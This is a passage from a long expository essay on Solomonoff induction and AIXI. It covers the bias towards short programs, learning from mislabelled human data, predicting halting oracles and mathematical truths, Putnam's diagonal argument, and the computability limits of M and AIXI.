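Sterkenburg notes that the main results hold for other standard scoring rules as well as log loss, including squared error. But all these rules treat every symbol in the stream as equally important, while people care about some more than others. Suppose a camera in a laboratory films both a flickering lamp and the dial of an experiment. One program predicts the flicker and saves 100 bits of log loss. Another program of the same length predicts the dial and saves 10. The first ends up with 2<sup>90</sup> times the weight of the second. A program that predicts both gets even more weight, but only if the code for the dial adds fewer than 10 bits to its length. Until the dial has produced more data, programs that ignore it may hold most of M's weight, even if the dial is the only thing anyone in the laboratory cares about.

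### The preference for short programs

Sensors, codes and scores come from outside the definition, but the preference for short programs appears to be built into it. Li and Vitányi's textbook, which Sterkenburg quotes, describes low Kolmogorov complexity as "an objective and absolute definition of 'simplicity'". Hutter also tries to keep human taste out of the definition in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011). He observes that many scientists are biased towards elegant or beautiful theories, while others prefer theories that are easy to calculate with. He presents Kolmogorov complexity as "a universal objective measure of complexity", and even says that science is the application of Ockham's razor.

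Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument for trusting simplicity in two steps. First, Solomonoff's predictors favour continuations that make the data more compressible. Second, Solomonoff proved that these predictors converge on the truth for essentially every source. Therefore, the argument goes, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg rejects this argument using a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. The theorem shows that the two constructions of M yield exactly the same family of priors. One construction feeds coin tosses to universal machines, and the other takes weighted averages over all "effective" sources, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The weights must be positive and a program must be able to approximate them too, but they need not depend on length. The second construction includes the assumption that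 the source is effective, and the proof shows that the resulting predictors are reliable under that assumption. Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all." The same kind of proof works for any countable list of hypotheses, so it doesn't depend on effectiveness in particular.

The weights matter little to convergence. Suppose an average gives "all zeros" a weight of 1/8 and some complicated source a weight of 2 to the minus 1,000. If the two weights are swapped, every hypothesis still has some weight, so the proofs of dominance and convergence still hold. But the limit on regret rises from 3 bits to 1,000 for a row of zeros and falls from 1,000 bits to 3 for the complicated source.

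The same applies to Sterkenburg's point about unfair coins. If a coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, the ten-bit input 1111111111 has a probability of about 0.35, and the three-bit input 000 has a probability of 0.001. Yet the universal machines compatible with this coin generate the same family of priors as those used with a fair coin.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. The weights can't add up to more than one, so at most a hundred programs can have a weight of 1% or more, and every program beyond a certain length must have less. The same holds for any other threshold. But this preference is so weak that weights could rise with length up to a million bits before falling. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that every predictor favours simplicity under some code, because a code can give short descriptions to whatever the predictor considers likely. For example, someone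 who expects emeralds to be blue in 2050 can claim to follow Occam's razor by using a language in which "grue" is shorter than "green".

In his Glass Bead essay, Negarestani draws on the same analysis and goes further. He calls the definition of simplicity as compressibility circular. He accepts Occam's razor only as a practical tool for people who understand the context in which they use it, because a false theory can be simpler than a true one in some contexts. He also argues that equating general intelligence with induction, and using the formal version of the razor to justify this, are "the fruits of the human's experiential-cognitive biases". If he is right, a definition meant to be free of human concepts would itself reflect human biases.

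The charge of bias has less support than the charge of circularity. Negarestani mostly argues that induction can't justify itself and that a general intelligence also needs deduction, reasoning towards explanations, and a grasp of meaning. Those are reasons to think that induction is not enough, but they don't show that the idea came from a human bias. He does recount Hume's view that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, but a human habit could still be a good method. The circularity objection applies to the claim that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, and the convergence theorem doesn't depend on that claim.

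*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) presents Rathmanner and Hutter's case alongside Sterkenburg's reply and treats the dispute as unsettled. But on the question of human concepts, Sterkenburg's argument helps the definition's defenders as much as it hurts them. If Solomonoff induction succeeds because of dominance, its preference for short programs stops mattering in the long run, even if that preference is a human taste.

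Solomonoff induction assumes that the source of its data is computable, and this assumption still matters however much data arrives. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *The New AI*, calls it "apparently harmless". Sterkenburg doubts that it is harmless, because he sees computability as a limit on what we can calculate, not on the world. Turing did design his machine as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. But very different definitions of computation have turned out to describe the same functions, which suggests that the notion is more than a convention, although humans came up with all of the definitions.

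### Learning what people call a dog

Human concepts cause a different kind of trouble when the data consist of human judgements. Imagine an inductor that receives a long series of pictures, each followed by a person's label, 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else, and has to predict the labels. The people are careful, but they always mistake wolves for dogs, and 2% of the pictures show wolves.

One program contains a correct account of which animals are dogs and treats labeling mistakes as random, with a 2% chance on each picture. It loses about 0.14 bits per label. A second program adds a description of how people mistake wolves for dogs, which takes another 1,000 bits, but it predicts every label correctly and loses nothing. After about 7,100 pictures the second program has made up for its extra length, and after 10,000 it has more than 2<sup>400</sup> times the weight of the first. When the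 next wolf appears, M assigns a probability of almost 1 to the label 1. The person does write a 1, so the prediction is correct even though the animal is not a dog.

M's data were about what people say, so that is what it has learned. A child who learns the word "dog" from the same people may later decide that they were wrong about the wolves. She took the word to refer to a kind of animal, so for her, whether something is a dog is a separate question from whether her teachers would call it one. She can investigate that question in other ways, such as by finding out what the animal's parents were.

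One possible repair is to penalize length more heavily, so that the program with random slips stays ahead. If every bit of program length counted ten times, the program that accounts for wolves would need about 71,000 pictures to overtake it. It would still overtake eventually, so the penalty would have to keep growing with the data, at a rate somebody would have to choose. The heavier penalty could also be partly avoided, because M is one of its own hypotheses and its description is probably much shorter than any account of dogs. M would incur the heavier penalty only on that description, and would then learn about the wolves under the ordinary penalty. Requiring each label to be predicted from its picture alone, with no memory of earlier labels, might prevent this, but people would still have to choose the size of the penalty.

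The example shows one limit on how far universal prediction can go beyond human frameworks. If M receives only human testimony, its predictions converge on that testimony. More labels from the same people would bring it closer to their mistakes, and a library of human writing would lead it to predict what people write, including the errors that nearly everyone shares. To correct the labels, it would need other evidence, such as DNA from the animals, and someone would have to think of supplying it.

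The example does support the hope in another respect, because M never has to adopt the labellers' concept of a dog. It can predict the labellers like any other part of the world, and it may find patterns in their mistakes that they don't know about, using distinctions they have no words for. But given both DNA and labels, M would learn to predict both, and nothing in the mathematics determines which of them settles whether an animal is a dog. People settle that by what they mean by the word, and a predictor that never adopted their concept can't be relied on to apply it correctly.

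### Reading the winning program

Even when a program predicts better than any human theory, people may be unable to learn much from it. Its instructions are steps like adding one to a register or moving a tape, and none of them is a statement that electrons exist. Equations have a milder form of this problem. The equations for force (F = ma) and electrical power (P = IV) have the same mathematical form. Students have to learn from someone what the letters stand for, but the program with the most weight under M comes with no such explanation.

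M predicts one stream of symbols, so a program that simulates a whole world must also find the camera in that world and print what the camera records, a step that physics textbooks leave out. The code need not mark where the simulation ends and the search for the camera begins. Favoring short programs makes the code harder to read, because using one piece of code for two purposes saves bits. As with the digits of pi, there may also be several winning programs to read.

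This did not trouble Solomonoff. In 1997 he wrote that he liked the way Carnap's method "went directly from data to probability distribution" without considering explanations. Sterkenburg connects this attitude to a theorem that the statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. If someone's probabilities for a series of coin tosses depend only on the numbers of heads and tails, and not on their order, that person predicts exactly as if averaging over coins with different unknown biases. De Finetti concluded that we need not talk about an unknown bias. One could say the same of the programs in M. Then nothing would need translating, but we would also have no reason to say that M describes what the world is like.

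If people had such a predictor, they could still experiment on it by feeding it invented records and seeing what it forecasts. A doctor might find that a patient's forecast improves when the record shows a higher dose of a drug, but not know whether the drug is responsible or whether doctors give higher doses to healthier patients. To find out, the doctor would have to propose an explanation in human terms and test it against further forecasts, much as researchers already do with patients.

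## Which truths can a universal predictor not reach?

The convergence theorem covers only worlds that a computer could simulate. Rathmanner and Hutter think this excludes very little. They appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step. They conclude from it that the computable sources include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". Sterkenburg observes that this conclusion needs a stronger claim than the thesis, perhaps that nature itself is computable, and he finds that claim hard to evaluate.

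### Matching any computable reasoner

The best-known defence of Solomonoff induction on this point comes from a 2009 email discussion between Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and two writers on AI, Abram Demski and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Demski had argued that an uncomputable universe is conceivable, so a universal prior should allow for one even if it is unlikely. Dai agreed in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff induction only tries to predict the universe as well as any computable method can, and doesn't assume that the universe itself is computable.

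This defence relies on the optimality property, which holds in any world. The regret bound also applies to the forecasts of a physicist who believes in uncomputable forces, if a computer could reproduce her reasoning.

Dai tried to refute the defence with an opponent who can calculate M's predictions and always emits the bit that M considers less likely. Guessing the bit that M favours is then wrong every time. Always guessing 0 does better by an unlimited number of correct guesses, because it is right whenever M favours 1. M must favour 1 infinitely often, since otherwise the data would end in an endless run of 1s and M would come to favour 1. Yudkowsky replied that log loss is the better measure. M loses at least one bit on every symbol, while a predictor that always gives a probability of one half loses exactly one. The regret bound keeps the difference between their total losses finite,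 so M's probabilities must approach one half.

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, and Dai offered one based on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is roughly the largest number that a program of size n can print before it halts, and it grows faster than any computable function. The data are runs of 1s of length BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on, each followed by a 0. In every round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if it is correct, and a bet on 1 pays 2<sup>−100</sup> whatever happens. Someone who understands the sequence knows that after the first few runs, the next 0 is too far away to guess, so she always bets on 1. An agent that relies on M bets on 0 whenever the round has a short enough description, such as "twice the length of the last run", because M assigns 0 a probability above 2<sup>−100</sup> there. Each of these bets loses very little, but the agent makes infinitely many of them. Yudkowsky's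 defence therefore holds for log loss but not for every kind of decision.

### A box that solves the halting problem

Suppose researchers find a box that goes through a numbered list of all programs and prints a 1 for each program that eventually halts and a 0 for each one that runs forever. The box solves the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve in every case.

M would predict this box well, because the answers contain very little information. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* credits Barzdin with the result that someone who knows n needs only about log n more bits to reconstruct the first n answers. Those bits can encode the count of programs that halt. For the first 1,048,576 programs, the count takes about 20 bits to write down. A short program that contains the count can run them all side by side until that count have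 halted. The others must run forever, so it can then print every answer. If the count is too low, the program stops waiting too early and prints a wrong answer, and if it is too high, the program waits forever and prints nothing.

If the rest of the code takes 500 bits, M's total log loss on these answers is at most about 530 bits. Every wrong guess adds at least one bit to this loss, so at most about 530 of the million guesses are wrong. Doubling the length of the list adds only about one bit to the bound.

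The same information can also be encoded in a form that M can't predict. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* discusses the halting probability Ω, the chance that a program written by coin tosses will halt. The first 20 binary digits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to 20 bits halt. But the digits are random in Martin-Löf's sense, so if a second box prints them, M predicts them hardly any better than someone who gives every digit a probability of one half.

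M also assigns zero probability to the first box being right about every program, and this probability is still zero after a trillion correct answers. M gives an individual infinite sequence positive probability only if the sequence is computable, and the complete list of right answers isn't. As the correct answers continue, M's weight keeps moving to longer programs, each containing a number that works for a longer stretch of the list.

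A person can come to believe that the box is a true halting oracle. She can check many of its answers by running programs until they halt or by proving that they never will. She might start by giving the box one chance in a billion of being an oracle and end up nearly certain that it is. None of M's hypotheses corresponds to this belief. But the belief gives her no lasting advantage in forecasting the box, because she can't work out its answers in advance.

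M can also learn to predict events that depend on the answers. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits can be anything, including uncomputable. They proved that M's probabilities for the repeated bits tend to one, provided the prediction rule divides by M(x0) + M(x1), and that the same holds for any other bits that a computable rule fixes. So if a lamp lights up whenever the box prints a 1, M will learn to predict the lamp from the box's output.

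This learning can be slow. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) show that M's errors on the repeated bits can add up to infinity, even though the errors tend to zero. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. When the task is to label a series of inputs and the correct rule runs within a fixed time limit, their bound grows only as a power of the rule's length, however complicated the inputs are.

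They also give an example about whether the sun will always rise. Suppose that M receives a daily record of sunrises, and between the entries it receives bits from a black box with no known connection to the sun. The sun rises every day, and M's probability that it will rise tomorrow tends to one. But for some uncomputable outputs of the black box, M's probabilities for all the future mornings multiply to zero, which means M assigns probability zero to the sun rising forever. Without the black box, that probability would tend to one. Such outputs have probability zero under every computable source, so nobody should expect to meet one in a computable world. In an uncomputable world, M can learn to predict each new instance of a law without ever assigning a high probability to the law holding forever.

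### Mathematics beyond calculation

M can learn to predict the answer to any mathematical question that a finite calculation can settle. Lattimore and his coauthors give the example of a list of programs that all halt, each followed by the first bit of its output. M learns to predict these bits even if the programs would take longer than the age of the universe to run, because M's definition puts no limit on running time. With enough examples, M could predict whether a number with a billion digits is prime, or whether a given theorem has a proof of under a million pages.

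*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently rich set of axioms leaves some sentences undecided, and no program can extend the axioms to settle every sentence consistently. Likewise, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with such axioms, so any assignment must be either uncomputable or inconsistent.

A stream of bits could give a verdict on every sentence of arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. M assigns probability zero to all the verdicts being consistent with one another and with Peano's axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. M can predict what a mathematician will write about an undecidable sentence, as it predicted the labels for dogs, but none of its programs contains a statement that the sentence is true.

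*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that sets prices for mathematical sentences, as if traders could buy shares that pay a dollar when someone proves the sentence. It sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. In the limit, the prices form consistent probabilities, and a sentence that the axioms leave open gets a probability strictly between zero and one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that these limiting probabilities dominate M and, unlike M, give positive probability to complete and consistent lists of verdicts on mathematical sentences. A prior can therefore be broader than M and still be the limit of a computable process. But the algorithm learns only from proofs, so it can give an undecidable sentence a probability without ever determining whether the sentence is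 true.

### Tarski, Berry and the limits of any formal prior

Giving M's programs a halting oracle would add hypotheses that no ordinary program can carry out, including the box, but programs with this oracle would have their own halting problem, which the oracle can't solve. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that a similar problem arises with any deterministic oracle, because the machines in the larger class can't compute the optimal predictor for that class.

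Dai considered a more ambitious repair in a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. The hypotheses would be descriptions in a powerful formal logic instead of programs, and shorter descriptions would still get more weight. But people may not know what a description predicts. A commenter asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai suggested that the description should add to the probability of whichever digit is correct, even though we don't know which.

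Dai's main objection uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could write the sentence "This sentence is not true" in the language, and it would be true exactly if it were not. Suppose an alien claims to have a device that correctly judges whether any sentence of the logic is true. The logic has no finite description of such a device, so the repaired prior gives the claim a probability of zero. Dai thinks that people would give it a small positive probability, and that a correct account of induction should too.

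Yudkowsky responded that zero might be the right answer. If the device could judge every statement about the universe, someone could ask it whether it is about to answer "no", and neither answer would be correct. Dai replied that his device judges only sentences of one fixed logic. A richer language can describe the device without contradiction, and describing the universe might require that language. Yudkowsky then proposed defining the device relative to a chosen theory of sets, but Dai found a sentence that this substitute would judge differently from his intended device.

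Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words". Take any prior P over whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below some extremely small threshold. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should have given x a much higher probability. When Demski asked whether the argument depends on tying probability to description length, Dai gave a version that uses only dominance. He constructs another prior, P′, which gives higher probabilities to a series of numbers that are very improbable under P. For the second number in the series, P's probability is below 1 in 7.6 trillion and P′'s is 1/9. For the third, P's is below one divided by a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and P′'s is 1/27. The ratio of P′'s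 probability to P's grows without limit, so P does not dominate P′.

One commenter objected that, for Solomonoff induction, a phrase like this doesn't count as a description of x, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai accepted that, but asked how we can rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us. Another commenter replied that we should then widen our notion of computation to include the device. But that would change the prior, and the new prior would have its own x.

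Reflective oracles can stop this climb from one level to the next. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that they answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. In the borderline cases where any definite answer would produce a contradiction, the oracle may answer at random. Kusum reports that the resulting class of predictors contains one that dominates all the rest. Because the oracle doesn't give definite answers to some questions, it isn't the truth-judging device that Dai described.

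Dai's arguments are strong evidence that no prior covers everything people can describe, but weaker evidence that people reason better than M, because they would apply equally to a person's own probabilities if someone could write those all down. People may seem to escape this problem only because they have never settled on one language for stating their hypotheses. Demski made the related point in the email discussion that any replacement for M we actually use will have to run on a computer, so it can't outperform M by more than a constant in log loss. It might still have other advantages, such as recognizing a halting oracle.

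### Different worlds with the same data

Even in a computable world, the data may not determine every truth. Two programs that predict the same thermometer readings may simulate different winds, and a wind gauge can distinguish them. Other programs differ but will always predict the same observations. Suppose one program simulates a universe in which distant galaxies drift out of reach and continue to exist. Another program is identical except that it deletes each galaxy once its light can no longer reach any instrument. If the deletion takes 50 extra bits of code, the first program has 2<sup>50</sup> times the weight of the second, and no observation will change that ratio.

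On a realist reading, a program's share of the weight is the probability that the world is as the program describes. The odds that the galaxies still exist are then about a quadrillion to one. This reading is attractive because scientists believe in things they can't observe and often cite simplicity as a reason. A realist would also hope for answers to larger questions, such as whether we live in a universe that runs on physics and has no creator. Dai's list of open problems includes what Solomonoff induction implies about that question.

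But these odds depend entirely on the assumption that shorter programs are more likely to be true. The convergence theorem doesn't support the odds, because it concerns predictions and both programs make the same ones. M would predict just as well if the programs' weights were reversed.

M's predictions don't determine a unique set of weights. Since M is one of its own hypotheses, one can halve every weight and then add 1/2 to M's own weight. The new sum gives every string the same probability as before, but every hypothesis other than M has half its former weight. A realist therefore has to defend one particular way of dividing M into hypotheses on grounds other than its predictions.

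On an instrumentalist reading, the programs are only steps in a calculation, and their combined forecast is all that matters. Everything Solomonoff and others have proved about convergence and regret remains true, but the instrumentalist can't use M to say whether the galaxies still exist. The same goes for more ordinary facts, such as what a particular dinosaur ate on a particular day, if no trace of the meal remains and nothing in the future depends on it. Most people think that question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it.

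Yudkowsky's defence works best on the instrumentalist reading. It treats the programs as methods of reasoning, which can be useful even if none of them describes the world correctly. If no program generates the world, all of M's programs are false as complete descriptions, including the one with the most weight. Someone who relies on this defence can claim that M would predict such a world about as well as any computable reasoner could, but can't also treat the weights as probabilities about what the world is like.

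## Why can no computer carry it out?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it learns every pattern that a computer could generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the underlying argument against Carnap's logic of induction in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his full theory. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam thought the aim of such a logic was to design a universal learning machine, and he proved that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern.

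### Putnam's diagonal argument

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that contains a copy of it and prints a sequence one bit at a time. Before each bit, the program calculates the predictor's probability for a 1. If this is more than one half, the program prints a 0, and otherwise it prints a 1. The predictor therefore gives every printed bit a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, because a program prints it, yet the predictor never learns it.

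A simple rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace can serve as the predictor. If k of the first n bits are 1s, the rule assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being a 1.

| Bits so far | Probability for a 1 | Bit printed | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
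| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The program prints 101010 and keeps alternating forever. Laplace's rule gives these six bits a combined probability of 1/140, a log loss of about 7.1 bits. Giving every bit a probability of one half would have produced a loss of only 6 bits. A predictor that expects alternation has zero loss, so the regret of Laplace's rule grows by at least one bit per symbol.

Adding alternation as a hypothesis doesn't help much. Suppose a new predictor gives half its weight to the sequence 1010... and half to Laplace's rule. It initially assigns a probability of 3/4 to a 1, so the program built to defeat it prints a 0. This eliminates the alternating hypothesis, and the program goes on to print 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Adding this sequence to the hypotheses would produce another predictor, which would fail on a different sequence.

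No single computable sequence defeats every computable predictor, since someone can always write a predictor for that sequence. But for any given predictor, a program not much longer than the predictor can generate a sequence that defeats it. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, M makes at most 10,100 wrong guesses on that sequence, while the predictor never does better than a coin toss.

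Leike and Hutter (2015) apply the same construction to M in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Suppose a computer could calculate M. Then a program could use M to always print a next bit whose probability under M is at most one half. If that program were 200 bits long, its output would, by dominance, have a probability under M of at least 2<sup>−200</sup>, however long the output became. But each printed bit would cut that probability at least in half, so after 201 bits it would be at most 2<sup>−201</sup>. These two bounds contradict each other, so M is not computable.

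Carnap could reject the demand that a method learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was the law that all the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and wanted to allow only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam answered that scientists' existing methods could establish the law about primes, so an adequate account of those methods must be able to as well. Solomonoff's theory, like Putnam's argument, includes such laws among those a method should be able to learn.

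Putnam also thought that science escapes his argument because people invent theories. He found it incredible that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He favoured a method in which people propose hypotheses over time and predictions come from the earliest one that still fits the data. This method will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes.

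Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and others, replies that this method receives its hypotheses from outside. If a program had to generate them, it would miss some, because no program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else. A Bayesian mixture that received the same hypotheses would do just as well. Putnam's argument therefore applies to every method that a computer can run on its own, whether or not it uses probabilities.

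### Letting programs fall silent

One of the models in Solomonoff's 1964 paper averages over all computable probability assignments, and he noted that no computer can calculate this average. The obstacle is that no computer can list all the hypotheses, which are the programs that never stop giving predictions. If a computer could list them, it could also average their predictions, and the average would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence. Putnam showed that no such predictor can exist.

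An algorithm can list all programs by writing out every string of bits in order of length, but many of these programs eventually stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can filter these out. The approach that Levin made rigorous keeps them all, which accounts for M's missing probability.

Keeping the silent programs also blocks the diagonal argument within this wider class. A program that prints the opposite of a prediction must first obtain the prediction. If the prediction never arrives, the program waits forever and is itself silent, which the class allows. The class can therefore contain a member that dominates all the others, such as M.

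A computer can also approximate M(x) from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, so every program eventually runs for as many steps as it needs. Whenever a minimal program for x finishes printing x, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls or exceeds M(x), and it eventually gets arbitrarily close to M(x).

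Mathematicians call a quantity with this property lower semicomputable, or semicomputable for short. Computability is stricter, because it requires a program that can calculate the quantity to within any margin of error the user names. M(x) is not computable because nobody can tell how much the programs still running will add to it.

Removing the silent programs from the sum would make it even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter examined a version of M that counts only programs that print forever. Including a program in this version requires knowing that it will never stop printing. For some reference machines, no program can produce estimates that settle on the values of this version.

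### Predictions that may still change

The predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) divided by M(x0) + M(x1). Suppose that the programs a computer has found so far contribute 3/64 to M(x0) and 1/64 to M(x1), so the estimate is 3/4. Later, a slow four-bit program finishes printing x1 and adds 1/16 to M(x1), which lowers the estimate to 3/8. Then a five-bit program finishes printing x0 and adds 1/32 to M(x0), which raises the estimate to 1/2. The estimate can move in either direction as more programs are found, even though the two totals never decrease.

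Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure can approximate the ratio from below. Their proof uses sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. If M's predictions were semicomputable, one could build a semicomputable rival that copies M on the free bits and predicts every repeat with certainty. M would have to dominate this rival. But if one calculates M's predictions by dividing by M(x), the probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one, and there is a sequence of this kind on which M keeps giving the repeats too little probability. The rival's probability for the sequence then exceeds M's by a factor that grows without limit, which contradicts dominance.

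Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that stays close to Putnam's original argument. Suppose that a program could approximate M's predictions from below. Another program could then construct a sequence as follows:

1. Consider longer and longer rows of 1s, and estimate M's probability for another 1 after each of them. M learns to predict endless 1s, so for some length this probability exceeds one half.
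2. Wait until one of the estimates exceeds one half. Since the estimates never overshoot, the true probability must exceed one half too.
3. Print that many 1s, and then a 0.
4. Search in the same way for a number of further 1s after which M again gives another 1 more than one half. Print them, add a 0, and repeat forever.

Each search succeeds because M would learn any sequence that eventually became all 1s. The program therefore prints an infinite, computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and just before each 0, M assigns a probability above one half to a 1. But M's predictions converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, so the supposed approximation from below can't exist.

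M's predictions are still limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision" in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. A user can stop the program at any time and take its current estimate, but cannot know how far that estimate is from the right value.

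The remaining error can be very large. Suppose the data are 10,000 bits long and the shortest program found so far that prints them has 3,000 bits. Many shorter programs are still running. If one of 2,900 bits eventually prints the data, it will have 2<sup>100</sup> times the weight of the 3,000-bit program, and it may predict the opposite next bit. The user can't wait for all the shorter programs to finish, because some never will and no general method can identify those, so even an estimate that hasn't moved for a year may still change.

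Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation eventually. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it fails, even if it keeps some weaker guarantees. If no computable rule determines when to stop, then, as Sterkenburg observes, no effective method can obtain the predictions.

### AIXI on the same scale

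AIXI has these problems too, and others of its own. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, a program could simulate AIXI and act as its environment. The program would give no reward as long as the agent did exactly what AIXI would do. Once the agent did anything else, the program would give the highest reward at every step from then on.

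AIXI gives this environment some starting weight w. As AIXI acts in the environment, it learns to predict the rewards its behaviour brings, so the value it expects from its own policy falls towards zero. But the environment fits everything that has happened, so its weight never drops below w. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible value, doing something else is therefore worth at least w. Eventually this exceeds the value AIXI expects from its own policy. That contradicts the definition of AIXI, which always follows the policy with the highest expected value, so no computer can run it.

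AIXI's choices can also be harder to approximate than M's predictions, partly because two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. Suppose the agent should press the left button in a tie. If a program's estimates for both buttons approach 0.5 and each is sometimes slightly ahead, its recommendation may switch back and forth forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one avoids this. It can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is clearly higher, so it will stop switching as the estimates settle.

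The other reason concerns planning over an unlimited future. Hutter's original definition for this case counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment produces nothing more, and another brings a tiny reward followed by endless zeros. The original agent chooses the tiny reward. To calculate values this way, a program would have to determine which environments never stop producing output. For some reference machines, no program can eventually settle on this agent's choices, or even on choices that are always within a small margin of optimal.

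Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, including those received before the environment stops producing output. They assume that rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can never lower the total, and the values are limit-computable. Therefore, for every reference machine and any fixed margin, some limit-computable version of AIXI has an expected reward within that margin of the best possible. The margin can also shrink to zero over time.

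| Level | What a program can deliver | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value to within any error the user names | Laplace's rule |
| Semicomputable | Estimates that rise towards the value and never overshoot | M's probability for a whole string |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that settle on the value at some unknown time | M's predictions; revised AIXI within a fixed margin |
| Beyond limit-computable | Estimates that may never settle | On some reference machines, M without silent programs and AIXI under the original definition with an unlimited future |

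Researchers often treat silence as the agent's death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of dying. They propose treating silence as ignorance about what comes next, and examine an agent that assumes the worst in that case. For many goals, a program can then approximate the best plan's value from below before any data arrive. Updating on data often destroys this property, just as it does for M, so their result doesn't directly improve on the limit-computable version of AIXI.

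### Can an unreachable ideal be a standard?

Sterkenburg tests the claim that M predicts about as well as any possible method, and concludes that there can be no universal learning machine. The difficulty is deciding which methods count as possible. If they are the computable ones, M is not among them. If they are the ones with semicomputable probabilities for whole strings, M is among them, but people need predictions, and M's predictions aren't semicomputable. If they are all the limit-computable predictors, M is among them but is no longer the best. With an oracle for the halting problem, Putnam's construction yields a limit-computable sequence that M never learns. The same argument works at each of the higher levels of computability that stronger oracles give.

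Reflective oracles partly solve this problem, because one of the methods that can consult such an oracle dominates all the others. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to print a 1 than a 0, and then prints the bit that is less likely according to the answer. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle has to answer with a fair coin toss. The program then prints each bit with a probability of one half, so a prediction of one half is correct. The oracle can be limit-computable, but the methods that use it form a narrower class than all limit-computable methods, and their users still can't know when an estimate has settled.

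A supporter could drop the claim that M is the best possible method and say only that M converges on every computable source. Sterkenburg then asks why anyone would prefer M to a simple average over all computable probability assignments, which has the same guarantee and no missing probability. M's probabilities for whole strings are semicomputable and the simple average's are not, but this advantage disappears when one uses M to predict the next bit.

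M can still serve as an ideal. Sterkenburg compares it to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers such as Jennifer Carr study standards of rationality that no person could meet but that people can approximate. For example, nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, but someone who finds a contradiction still knows that something is wrong. Leike and Hutter add that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful in practice. M's predictions meet this condition, and so does the revised AIXI within a fixed margin.

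A comparison with M can reveal a forecasting method's shortcomings even though nobody can calculate M. Suppose a method has a total log loss of 5,000 bits on some record, and a search finds a 3,000-bit program that prints the whole record. M's total log loss is then at most 3,000 bits, so the method did at least 2,000 bits worse than M. Further searching can't overturn this conclusion, because it can only lower the upper bound on M's loss. But no search can show in general that a method is within 10 bits of M, since a shorter program might always turn up.

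Such comparisons don't show which method to use next. Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable reference machine and suitable limits on the calculation. He thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" His objection is strong against using the ideal to design methods, but weaker against using it to measure past performance, provided that people fix the reference machine before they look at the results.

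## How much depends on the choice of reference machine?

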